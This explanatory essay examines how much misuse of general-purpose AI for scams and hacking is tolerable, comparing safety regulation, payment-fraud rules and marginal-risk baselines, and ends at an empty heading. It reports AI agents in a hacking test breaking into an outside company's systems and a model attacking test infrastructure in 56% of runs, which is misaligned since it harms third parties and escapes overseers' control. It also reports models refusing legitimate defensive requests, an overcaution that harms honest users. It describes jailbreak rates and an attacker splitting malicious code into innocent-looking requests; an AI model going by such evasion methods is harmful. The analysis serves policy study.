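# How much misuse of general-purpose AI is tolerable: scams, hacking and the setting of harm thresholds

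## Misuse of general-purpose AI and the harm that remains

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, such as writing, coding and using software. Criminals and government hackers use these models to write to fraud victims, translate, debug malicious code and look for weak points in other people's computers. *Misuse* usually means this kind of use, by a person who intends harm. Developers respond with *safeguards*, a loose term for anything that makes misuse harder, from training a model to refuse certain requests to checking who holds an account. No known combination of safeguards stops all misuse, so anyone who releases a model accepts some harm, whether or not they say how much.

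OpenAI made a decision of this kind in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed in Critical, its highest risk category for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, nonetheless concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

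"Sufficiently" could mean that the expected damage stays under a fixed limit, that the good Astra does outweighs the damage, that attackers could do nearly as much with other companies' models, or only that the burden of the next safeguard on honest users would outweigh its benefit. A release can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a model that helps a million programmers and one very capable criminal may do more good than harm but still exceed a fixed limit on damage.

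OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It does not specify how likely such an event may be before the safeguards count as insufficient. An internal committee makes that judgement after weighing the model's abilities, the ways they could lead to disaster, the evidence for the safeguards and the risk that other developers' models already pose. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that it was very unclear what level of assurance against misuse would be enough, which seems a fair reading of the policy. The definition of severe harm also excludes nearly all ordinary crime. A fraud ring that steals $50 million falls short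 of it by a factor of thousands. OpenAI says its safeguards address lesser harms too, but the promise to "sufficiently minimize" covers only severe ones.

### The same words from a defender and an attacker

Most of the difficulty comes from *dual use*, meaning that the same ability can serve both honest and harmful ends. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for the flaws on the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of common weaknesses in web software. A company's tester might send this request before a launch, and someone who has stolen the code might send an identical one to find a way to break in.

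The same problem arises with fraud. A supplier's accounts clerk might ask for a polite email telling a customer that an invoice is overdue and that the supplier's bank details have changed. Someone impersonating the supplier could make the same request, and writing that email would be most of the crime. The only false thing in the email would be the account number, which need not appear in the request. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a report on accounts the company had banned, places a meaningful share of the activity it found in this "gray zone", with tasks such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website.

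A filter that reads only the request must either serve or refuse everyone who sends the same one, but it can take into account what share of those senders are malicious. Suppose, for illustration, that one overdue-invoice request in a thousand comes from a fraudster. Refusing them all produces 999 *false positives* (legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks) for every fraudulent request it stops, and the fraudster can still write the email by hand. Most requests to write an exploit, find vulnerable targets across the internet and run it against them presumably come from attackers, so refusing them blocks few legitimate users. Linder and colleagues suggest grading requests along these lines, by how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how bad the attack would be, how much expertise it takes, how much it helps defenders and how often legitimate users ask. This gives a developer a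 defensible basis for deciding which requests to refuse, but Linder and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reliably deduce intent from the request alone.

Asking people why they want something does not help much, because anyone can type a good reason. Linder and colleagues show two requests for the same actions that differ only in their opening words; three leading models refused one and complied with the other. Models can also err in the opposite direction, by refusing legitimate requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied legitimate requests from students defending live computer systems in a competition. Models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned being authorised, against 11.6% of the others. Perhaps the models had learned that people who announce their authorisation are often lying, which would be a reasonable thing to learn. The models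 dated from 2024, so the rates are out of date, but a claim of authorisation is still weak evidence because anyone can make one.

An account's history, the pattern across conversations and a check on the user's identity give better evidence than a single request. Attackers also know that a single request can reveal little. OpenAI describes a Russian-speaking operator who, after its models refused openly malicious requests, asked for pieces that each had an innocent use, such as code for reading the credentials stored in a browser. The operator then probably assembled them into malware elsewhere.

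### Fraud, intrusion and models that misbehave unasked

Scams and fraud deceive people. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation, translation and keeping victims talking. In an intrusion, the attacker exploits a weakness in software or a network to get in without permission. The two overlap in phishing, where the attacker sends a message that tricks someone into giving up a password, then uses the password to get into the system.

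Scams and hacking are still worth treating separately because the safeguards face different material. A scam message can look like any ordinary message, which leaves a filter little to detect, while a request for intrusion help often contains technical content that an expert can grade. The losses are also distributed differently. Linder and colleagues note that a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the total harm, so an average can mislead badly. Astra's Critical rating covers only intrusion, so it does not indicate how much the model would help a scammer.

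Misuse also differs from *misalignment*, where a model acts against the wishes of the people using it. Before Astra's release, AI agents running a hacking test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, without any malicious user being involved. OpenAI later gave models the hardest hacking tasks from that exercise to test whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its production safeguards, attacked the infrastructure in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

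The harm from a misaligned model may look just like the harm from a criminal, but the remedy is different. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) sorted real incidents by who, if anyone, intended the harm. In misuse, only the user does. In "harm by design", the developer does too, and in an AI failure, nobody does. These categories help identify whom to act on. Identity checks, for example, may stop a malicious user but do nothing about a model that attacks a third party on its own initiative. Hoffmann admits that the categories are hard to separate in practice, since outsiders often cannot tell whether a criminal misused an existing model or built a harmful one from scratch.

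### Uplift, residual harm and two kinds of threshold

*Uplift* is how much a model improves an attacker's results compared with working without it. If a fraud crew gets money from 3 of every 1,000 emails it writes unaided and from 5 of every 1,000 that a model writes, the uplift is 2 per 1,000. Uplift can also be measured in ways other than success rate. For Astra, OpenAI asked whether the model reduced the expertise, time, cost or effort that an attack takes.

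*Residual harm* is the harm still expected after all safeguards are in place. If refusals and account bans stop most of the crew's requests, but the crew is still expected to steal $40,000 a year with help from the requests that get through, that $40,000 is residual harm. The idea comes from older safety engineering, which, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains, separates the risk before mitigation from the risk that remains afterwards. The crew would have stolen some of the $40,000 anyway, and the risk that a release adds to a stated baseline is called *marginal risk*.

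A *risk threshold* is a limit stated as the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) offers a template for one. A company could fill it in to say that its model must not add more than one percentage point to the chance that cybercriminals cause $100 million of damage in a year.

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability that triggers safeguards when a model reaches it. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if, for example, it can find and build working *zero-day* exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to those who could fix them) in many hardened systems without human help.

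Developers have mostly set thresholds for capability, which testers can measure, rather than for risk, which is what people actually care about. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a reason for this beyond convenience: with dual-use models, the risk often stems from the capability itself. But Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, point out that the likelihood of malicious use also depends on the skills, resources and intentions of the people who might attempt it, all of which are hard to observe. A model with the same test scores can pose different levels of risk depending on how many able criminals there are and how good the defences are.

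Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise in which a company first decides how much risk it would accept, then works out which capabilities would push risk past that point. It would base its decisions mainly on those capabilities, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. This is probably the best arrangement available for now, but it depends on the first step. Without a risk limit, a company can use a capability threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but not when to stop.

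### Why misuse cannot reach zero

A developer could meet a limit of zero misuse by not releasing its model, but attackers would still have other models, including *open-weight* ones. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer can neither monitor nor withdraw it. Withholding a model would also prevent every good use of it, including some that work directly against crime. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others were using it to run them. The estimate is the company's own and counts uses rather than money saved or stolen, but it means that withdrawing the model would also deprive potential victims of a way to identify scams.

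The other way is to release the model and block everything that could be misuse. The competition study gives an idea of how much legitimate work this would block, although its models were nowhere near blocking all misuse. Campbell and colleagues counted 12.2% of 2,390 legitimate requests as refused, including vague answers and polite deflections as well as flat denials. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing off ways in, and 34.3% for analysing malware. Requests to read through logs, which sound nothing like an attack, were never refused.

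Newer safeguards are tighter, but they also block legitimate work. Defenders often write a small working exploit to confirm that a flaw is real and to decide what to fix first. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks under its ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a *trusted access* programme that gives riskier abilities only to users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. OpenAI chose to block almost all of this legitimate activity for the general public in order to deny it to attackers. Trusted access restores much of the benefit, but a criminal can take over a trusted account, which OpenAI lists among the threats it plans for.

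Some misuse gets through even heavy blocking. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks chosen for their difficulty, so about one in twelve got past the model's own training. The released product has other safeguards behind that training, and the figure is not an estimate of real-world misuse. Still, OpenAI considers it likely that any model of this type will have some jailbreaks that work across many prohibited requests. Once a developer has blocked the obvious attacks, the remaining misuse is the kind that looks most like ordinary work, so blocking more of it means refusing more and more legitimate requests.

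### Who decides, and in what order

OpenAI itself made the decision about Astra. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, made a recommendation, and senior leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. Under OpenAI's policy, a board committee oversees such decisions. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds. A legislature can go further by writing a limit into law or deciding who pays for any harm.

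Misuse mostly harms people and organizations that have no say in the developer's decision, such as people who lose their savings, hospitals and firms whose networks go down, and customers whose data leaks. Honest users are harmed when safeguards wrongly block them. The developer may suffer lawsuits and bad press, but it also earns the revenue from the release. This is a reason to want the developer's choice in a form that outsiders can check, though it doesn't show that the developer will choose badly.

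Setting a tolerable level of misuse, or judging one that a company has set, first requires a principle for weighing harm against benefit. The next steps are to establish a baseline, the fraud and hacking that already happen, and to estimate uplift, which is how much AI adds to that baseline. Expected annual loss combines these into one figure by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The law may rule out some levels of misuse regardless of the expected loss. A level that remains has to be written as a threshold specific enough that two evaluators with the same evidence would agree on whether a model had crossed it. The last step is to test, before and after release, whether the safeguards keep misuse below that threshold. A bad result may mean revisiting the loss estimate as well as the safeguards.

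## Choosing a principle for tolerable harm

Suppose that fraud costs a country $10 billion a year, and that a new model, with all its safeguards working, would add $40 million. Nobody can predict a real model's effect this exactly, but assuming a known figure isolates the question of whether to tolerate it. Regulators of factories, nuclear plants, railways and payments have answered similar questions using mainly four principles, which lead to different conclusions about the $40 million: setting a fixed ceiling, reducing harm until further effort would be grossly disproportionate, weighing harm against benefit, and comparing the harm with what already exists.

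### A fixed ceiling

A ceiling rules out any harm above a set level, however large the benefits. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), applies ceilings to the risk of death. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (HSE, 2001) sets them at 1 in 1,000 per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 per year for members of the public whom others expose to a risk for the good of society. HSE treats a risk below 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable. Under its separate limit for disasters, the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if the accident is estimated to happen more often than once in 5,000 years.

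A ceiling can also be a share of the harm that already exists. In 1986 the NRC, which regulates nuclear power in the United States, set a goal that a normally operating plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. The same share of $10 billion in fraud would be $10 million, and the harm from the model would be four times that. A 1% ceiling would be $100 million, and the harm would be well below it.

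No calculation can show which percentage is right. HSE based its limit for disasters on Canvey Island, a group of industrial installations on the Thames where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE cautions that the limit may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Fraud is even less like an industrial accident, so anyone who wants a ceiling for it will have to argue for a new number.

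Setting a threshold for tolerable harm will probably require more than one principle. Fraud losses of $40 million average 80 cents each across 50 million adults, but the same total could mean that 4,000 people lose $10,000 each. Britain's Health and Safety Executive faced this problem with domestic gas. The average risk of death from gas was 1 in 1,510,000 per year, below the broadly acceptable level, but some landlords were skipping safety checks and putting their tenants in much greater danger. The agency took enforcement action anyway. A ceiling on fraud could likewise limit both the total loss and the chance that someone in the most exposed group loses their savings.

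### Reduction until more effort is grossly disproportionate

HSE says its ceilings "rarely bite", because most industries do much better than the limits require. The rule that usually constrains employers is that they must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The legal test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. A workplace owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a precaution only if the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

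This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a precaution has to be worth at least what it costs, because ALARP requires the precaution unless its cost is far greater than its benefit. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to save five staff from bruised knees is obviously disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. HSE has no formula for the cases in between, but its guidance on cost-benefit analysis reports the rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors start from. The inspectors expect an operator to spend up to three times the value of the benefit where workers are at risk, up to twice the value for low risks to the public, and up to ten times for high ones.

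Suppose the developer of the $40 million model could add identity checks that would prevent $15 million of the fraud and cost $25 million a year. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the checks. With a factor of two, the developer must spend up to $30 million to prevent $15 million of harm, so it has to add them. It would not have to add a further filter that prevents another $5 million of harm but costs $60 million, even with a factor of ten. The developer may therefore stop at $25 million of residual harm. Nobody chose that figure in advance, and because HSE expects periodic reviews, it should fall if better safeguards become cheaper.

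The rule needs some adaptation to fit AI. The 1949 judgement concerns sacrifices made by the owner, whereas much of the burden of blocking misuse falls on honest users whose requests the model refuses. If the rule ignores their lost work, blocking nearly everything will seem to require little sacrifice. HSE also settles most cases by looking at good practice, which it works out with employers, unions and other interested parties. For a new technology with little agreed practice, its inspectors have to compare the risk with the sacrifice directly, which requires estimates that AI developers mostly lack.

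ALARP on its own also has no upper limit, so a developer that had used every practicable safeguard could release a model that added $4 billion to fraud. HSE avoids this by combining ALARP with a ceiling. It treats risks above the ceiling as unacceptable whatever the benefits, and requires risks below it to be reduced under ALARP.

### Weighing harm against benefit

If the model is worth $500 million a year to honest users, its benefit exceeds its harm by $460 million, so it passes a simple weighing of the two. This is roughly what people mean when they say that a technology's benefits outweigh its risks. HSE's main objection to relying on this test alone is that it sets no upper limit on risk, though some risks are too likely or too extreme for any benefit to justify.

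Comparing totals can also excuse carelessness. Suppose the developer skipped a $1 million safeguard that would have prevented $15 million of fraud. The release would still pass, because $500 million is far more than $40 million. The developer should therefore weigh each safeguard as well as the release as a whole.

The harder problem is that the gains and losses fall on different people. The $500 million might go mostly to software companies and their customers, while the $40 million comes out of pensions. Subtracting the loss from the gain assumes that a dollar matters equally to both groups, and that one person's gain can make up for another's loss.

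### Comparison with what already exists

European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If fraudsters could already steal $38 million of the $40 million with other companies' models, the new model adds only $2 million. By this standard the new model is very nearly as good as existing ones, and a developer might call the difference negligible.

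The principle works better for railways than for AI models. A new train usually replaces an old one, so the total risk stays level or falls if each train is at least as safe as the last. When a new AI model is released, the old ones often remain in use. Williams and colleagues also point out that the reasoning would sound odd in aviation, where an airline would hardly ask its regulator to let it relax safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

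### Why card fraud is an imperfect guide

Payment companies face a problem closer to this one, because they already tolerate a measured amount of crime. EU rules adopted in 2017 require *strong customer authentication*, which is extra proof of identity such as a code sent to the customer's phone, for many online payments. The check stops thieves but also hinders honest buyers. Consult Hyperion (2017), a payments consultancy, reported criticism that an earlier draft of the rules would have required the check for up to 70% of online transactions.

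Under the final rules' article on *Transaction risk analysis*, a company may skip the check for payments it identifies as low-risk, provided that its fraud rate is no higher than a reference rate. The article on *Calculation of fraud rates* defines the fraud rate as the value of fraudulent remote transactions, whether or not the money is later recovered, divided by the value of all remote transactions. For online card payments the reference rates are 0.13%, 0.06% and 0.01%, with the lowest applying to the largest payments. A company that handles €1 billion of small payments could therefore have €1.3 million of fraud and still use the exemption. AsktheEU's *PSD2 RTS* is a request from the public for the data behind these three rates, and anyone who publishes a limit on misuse should expect similar requests.

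The exemption lets companies bother their customers less if they keep fraud low, and that incentive is worth copying. But a limit on the rate of fraud does not limit the total amount. According to the EBA (2025), the EU's banking regulator, fraud across all payment types in the European Economic Area held steady at about 0.002% of value in 2024, while the sum stolen rose from €3.5 billion to €4.2 billion. Similarly, an AI developer could halve the share of requests that come from criminals and still see losses grow if total use tripled.

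Misuse also differs from factory accidents because criminals look for ways round safety measures. The EBA found that strong authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed for, but that fraudsters are increasingly manipulating customers into making the payments themselves. This year's fraud rate may therefore be a poor predictor of next year's, especially once attackers have had time to study the safeguards.

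A bank also sees the payment and usually hears from the customer afterwards, so it can calculate its fraud rate. An AI developer may see only a request for a polite letter. The fraudster sends the letter through another company's email service and collects the money through a bank, so the developer may never learn of the crime. The developer cannot measure misuse of its model as a card company can measure fraud, because other firms hold most of the evidence.

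Finally, a company that refunds its customers has a direct financial reason to prevent fraud. Even in payments, this incentive is incomplete. FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024* reports that users bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers, mostly because scammers had tricked them into sending the money. Those users can at least move to another bank, whereas someone who loses money to an AI-written scam may never have used the model or heard of its developer.

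### Whether anyone may accept losses for strangers

People's tolerance for harm depends on more than the size of the loss. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr used accident and economic statistics to infer which risks society had accepted. He concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them, and that the acceptable risk rises steeply with the benefit.

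Starr's method assumes that people approve of the risks they live with. Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) tested this in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* by asking 76 people to judge 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally considered the current risks too high, and the risks they perceived had little relation to the benefits. They said they would accept more risk for greater benefits, but the trade-off depended on qualities of the risk, such as whether people took it on voluntarily. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but the result is a good reason not to assume that the public has agreed to the present level of fraud.

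Who bears the loss also matters. HSE notes that a hazard with a low average risk can still cause public concern if it falls unfairly on vulnerable groups, such as the young or the elderly. Fraud victims do not choose the risk, may get nothing from the model the fraudster used, and sometimes cannot earn the money back. This suggests a lower tolerable level of harm than for a risk that users take on for their own benefit.

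Some people would go further and say that no level is tolerable, because nobody has the right to trade away a stranger's savings. If I may not take $100 from my neighbour to give $1,000 to someone else, it is unclear why a company may release a product that it expects to do much the same. The usual reply is that companies already make this trade with every release. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies implicitly decide how much risk is acceptable whenever they choose to release a model.

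The reply shows that withholding a number is no more innocent than publishing one, and outsiders can at least dispute a published number. But companies already impose losses on strangers without asking, and that is hardly a reason to let them continue, so the developer's right to choose the number still needs a justification.

A better answer is that the objection, taken literally, would forbid far too much. Telephones, cars and cash all help criminals, and their makers know it, but few people think that selling them violates the rights of every future victim. Releasing a model is different from robbing a neighbour because the developer takes no one's money, and the criminals who do are responsible for their own choices. The victim's loss is just as large, though, and a developer that can foresee it and easily prevent it has little excuse for not doing so.

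The objection still supports stronger protection for people who did not consent. HSE's limits provide a precedent, since the limit for the public is ten times stricter than the limit for workers. The objection also supports giving the decision to someone who answers to the likely victims, and compensating those who lose the most. These measures don't amount to consent, but together they would give victims much less reason to complain.

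### Limits on risk or limits on capability

Whoever decides must also choose what the limit applies to. The $40 million in the example concerns risk, while most developers' limits concern capability. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled because they directly specify how much harm is too much. A capability threshold leaves that judgement implicit. For example, two models might be equally good at holding long, persuasive conversations, but one is available only to verified businesses and anyone can download the other. Both would reach the same capability threshold, although the downloadable model would probably lead to far more fraud.

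The case against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. If an honest estimate of the added fraud runs from $4 million to $400 million, nobody can tell whether a model exceeds a limit of $50 million. The limit also gives a developer that wants to launch a reason to favour the low end, and so many inputs are uncertain that it could do this without lying outright. A test of whether a model can carry out a particular scam has its own problems, but two laboratories can at least run it and compare results.

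Koessler and colleagues therefore propose a compromise in which a risk limit serves mainly to set the capability thresholds. In the fraud case, a company might start with a limit of $50 million in losses a year. It would work out which abilities could push losses past that limit, such as holding hundreds of convincing conversations with victims at once, and how well a model would have to perform before this became likely. Its testers would then use that level of performance as the threshold.

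The company still needs the unreliable estimate to choose the capability level, but it makes the estimate earlier, before a finished model and a launch date give it a reason to prefer a particular answer. It also has to write down the link between ability and harm, which outsiders can then criticise. The company will need to revise this link regularly, because a harmless level of ability may become dangerous if more criminals learn to use it, or harmless again if banks improve their defences. Koessler and colleagues would give risk thresholds a more direct role if the estimates became more reliable.

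*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a later proposal that Schuett co-wrote, still relies on expected harm. It would sort AI systems into categories on that basis and specify in advance which safeguards each category requires. This replaces a single line between acceptable and unacceptable with several categories, so a somewhat wrong estimate may put a model in the neighbouring category without changing a ban into unrestricted approval.

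### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Both kinds of threshold depend on the baseline chosen for marginal risk. Fraud existed long before AI, so it would make little sense to attribute all $10 billion of it to a new model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Analysts first use historical rates, incident reports and expert advice to estimate how often an attack would happen and succeed without language models. They then estimate the same quantities with a model available, and the difference is the marginal risk.

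Koessler and colleagues also advise stating the difference in absolute terms, because percentages can mislead. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a 0.4% increase in fraud sounds tiny but amounts to $40 million.

The baseline could be a world without AI, the technology of some past year, the developer's own previous model or a competitor's current one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* sorts these into pre-AI baselines, which leave out modern AI systems, and post-AI baselines, which include the most dangerous models already available. It found that developers' policies did not consistently specify which kind they used. The choice can decide the result. The model in the example adds $40 million in fraud compared with a world without AI, but only $2 million if existing models already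 enable $38 million of the same fraud and are included in the baseline.

A baseline that moves with each release creates another problem. Suppose a regulator allows any model that adds no more than $50 million a year to fraud, compared with the models already available, and developers release three models in turn.

| Release | Added since the previous release | Added since before AI | Verdict under the $50 million limit |
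|---|---|---|---|
| First | $40 million | $40 million | Pass |
| Second | $40 million | $80 million | Pass |
| Third | $40 million | $120 million | Pass |

A single model that added $120 million at once would have failed, but the three releases cause the same harm without breaking the rule because each one raises the baseline for the next. A developer could exploit this on purpose. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a company can reduce the marginal risk of each release by moving at the same pace in smaller steps. More companies make the problem worse. If ten of them each add 1% to the harm in a month, the total rises by about 10%.

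Harm grows faster still if the limit is a percentage of whatever harm AI already causes, because each permitted increase is larger than the last. Starting from $40 million, ten further releases that each add 10% would bring the total to about $104 million. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns of such exponential growth and is especially critical of comparing one open-weight release with the last. A company can lower the baseline by withdrawing a closed model that proves dangerous, but it cannot withdraw an open-weight one, so a baseline built on open-weight models tends only to rise.

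The obvious remedy is to keep a fixed baseline from before modern AI and limit the cumulative harm above it. If the limit were $100 million, the third release in the table would exceed it. But its developer could fairly object to bearing the whole burden when the earlier two releases had used up most of the allowance. Fisheries have a similar problem when many boats share one stock, and they generally need an authority to set quotas. A single AI company can report its own contribution to the total, but it can't enforce a cumulative limit on its competitors.

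### Whether refusing prevents anything

The developer of the third model has a stronger complaint if its model offers criminals nothing new. If a fraudster can get the same help elsewhere for free, refusing it seems to inconvenience honest users without protecting anyone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts much of this argument. It says an open model adds minimal risk if it only repeats capabilities that are already cheap and accessible, and it would reserve the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones. It also cautions that comparing a model with others at release does not settle how much harm it could cause later.

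Several developers' safety policies allow the same reasoning about competitors' models. According to Williams and colleagues, it works only if criminals know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. A scammer may know only the most famous chatbot, lack the skill to run an open-weight model, or use one model to plan an attack and another to write the messages. The developer must also establish that its competitor's model is as capable and less well protected, which is difficult when companies often struggle to assess their own models.

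The argument probably holds best for skilled hackers, who can find and run other models, and for simple help available everywhere, such as correcting the grammar of an email. It seems weaker for opportunists. If 70% of would-be fraudsters would switch to another model without losing income and the rest would give up, refusing them all would prevent 30% of the harm, or $12 million of the $40 million.

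Letting every developer use the argument at once also creates a problem. If two models could each enable the same $40 million of fraud, withdrawing either one would not reduce the fraud, so each developer could truthfully say that its marginal risk was zero. Together, the developers would still be responsible for $40 million. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who becomes ill after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's owner could say that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some places would hold all the owners liable.

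The availability of other models still matters, mainly for deciding which safeguards are worth having. The identity checks described earlier would cost $25 million and prevent $15 million of fraud if criminals could not switch to another model. If two thirds of that fraud moved to another model, the checks would prevent $5 million. They would then cost five times their benefit, and a developer using a factor of two could leave them out. But the $10 million that moved would still count towards the cumulative total, and if that total were above the ceiling, somebody would still have to reduce it.

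## Measuring the harm that already happens

The $10 billion of fraud in the earlier example was imaginary, and real countries have only rough estimates. The FTC (2025), the US consumer protection agency, estimates that Americans lost between $31.3 billion and $195.9 billion to fraud in 2024. A ceiling of 1% of existing fraud would let a model add $313 million under the low estimate and almost $2 billion under the high one. An error in the baseline also causes an error in any estimate of marginal risk.

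### Money, victims or days of disruption

Most frauds are small, but a few large ones account for most of the money lost. In England and Wales, 70% of frauds that involved a loss in the year to March 2025 cost the victim less than £250, according to the ONS, the national statistics office. Only 1% cost £10,000 or more, and in 70% of cases the victim got everything back. In the United States, the FTC found that 13% of people who reported a loss in 2024 had lost $10,000 or more, and that their losses made up 93% of the total.

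Most victims suffer small thefts, many of which banks refund, while a minority who lose a great deal account for most of the money lost. If a model helped scammers run long investment cons, total dollar losses could therefore rise steeply with hardly any change in the number of victims.

Money is a worse measure of the harm from intrusions. A hospital that restores its systems from backups and refuses to pay a ransom may report a loss of zero, even if it cancelled two weeks of operations. Days of disruption would be a better measure of that harm. Deaths matter more than either, but they are hard to attribute to an intrusion because many of the patients who die were already seriously ill.

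Averages can also mislead. In February 2025 the FBI announced that North Korea was responsible for stealing $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. The theft was more than three times the $435 million that victims of data breaches reported to the FBI in all of 2025. Averaged over five years, it becomes $300 million a year, which doesn't describe the year of the theft or the years without one that large, so a baseline for intrusion should give the worst single event separately.

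Developers sell their models worldwide, but most of the reliable statistics are national. If American banks improved their defences and scammers turned to victims in countries that collect little data on fraud, the American figures would improve, but the world might be no better off. A national baseline is still the practical choice, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of global harm.

### The official figures

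The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center, a website where victims report online crime. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), an FTC statement to Congress, gives the latest totals from the FTC's separate database, which combines reports from the public with those from nearly 180 other sources.

ONS interviewers visit a sample of households and ask about crimes in the past year, including those that nobody reported. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, tracks it using reports from banks and other financial firms. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy has summarised FinCEN's yearly totals.

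| Source | Period | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | 2025 | Complaints of online crime and the losses in them | 1,008,597 complaints, $20.9 billion |
| FTC | 2025 | Consumer fraud reports and the losses in them | 3 million reports, $15.9 billion |
| ONS | Year to June 2026 | Crimes against people in households, reported or not | 4.5 million frauds, 817,000 cases of hacking or viruses |
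| Center for Cybersecurity Policy, from FinCEN data | 2024 | Ransomware payments in financial firms' reports | 1,476 incidents, $734 million |

Adding the FBI and FTC loss totals would give $36.8 billion, but the FBI passes some of its complaints to the FTC, so the sum would count those losses twice. According to GAO's *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (2026), at least 13 federal agencies work against scams, each largely on its own. This probably helps explain why the United States has no single total.

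Estimates of ransomware losses depend heavily on who reports them. The FBI recorded only $32 million in losses for 2025, less than a twentieth of the ransomware payments in FinCEN's data for 2024. The FBI calls its figure artificially low because some victims report no loss, others report directly to a field office, and the figure normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and repairs.

FinCEN's series also has gaps, since it covers only reported payments. The Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026) treated the fall in ransomware payments as good news. Payments fell by a third from their 2023 peak of $1.1 billion, but the number of incidents fell by only about 2%, from 1,512 to 1,476. The size of the improvement therefore depends on whether ransomware is measured by dollars paid or by number of attacks.

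### Victims who never complain

The FTC's range for 2024 is so wide because few victims report fraud, and nobody knows what share of the worst-hit victims do. The best evidence comes from a study that used customer records from companies in nine FTC cases to check how many victims had complained. About 2.0% had complained in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases where it was higher.

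The high estimate applies these rates to all reported losses. Victims reported $154 million in losses under $1,000, and dividing by 2.0% gives $7.7 billion. They reported $12.6 billion in larger losses, and dividing by 6.7% gives about $188 billion. The total is roughly $196 billion.

However, none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, and losses of that size made up $11.8 billion of the reported total. The low estimate assumes that everyone who lost that much complained, so it scales up only the smaller losses. Adding these to the $11.8 billion gives a total of $31.3 billion.

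Neither assumption is likely to be right. People who lose their savings have more reason to report the loss than people who lose $50, but some are too ashamed or don't know whom to tell. If victims reported one third of the losses of $10,000 or more, the total would be about $55 billion. The reporting rate for these large losses has not been measured, and it accounts for nearly all the uncertainty in the total.

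A survey avoids the problem by asking people directly. The ONS estimate of 4.5 million frauds is about 13 times the 348,944 that victims reported directly to Report Fraud, the national reporting service. But the survey leaves out businesses and people in care homes, and a sample of households will contain few very large losses because they are rare. The survey is a good guide to how often fraud happens but a much weaker guide to how much money victims lose.

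Survey wording also matters. CBS News' *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam* reported a 2026 survey in which 17% of consumers said they had lost money to a digital security breach. A baseline needs an annual rate, which can't be calculated from a question about whether something has ever happened.

### Totals that grow in the telling

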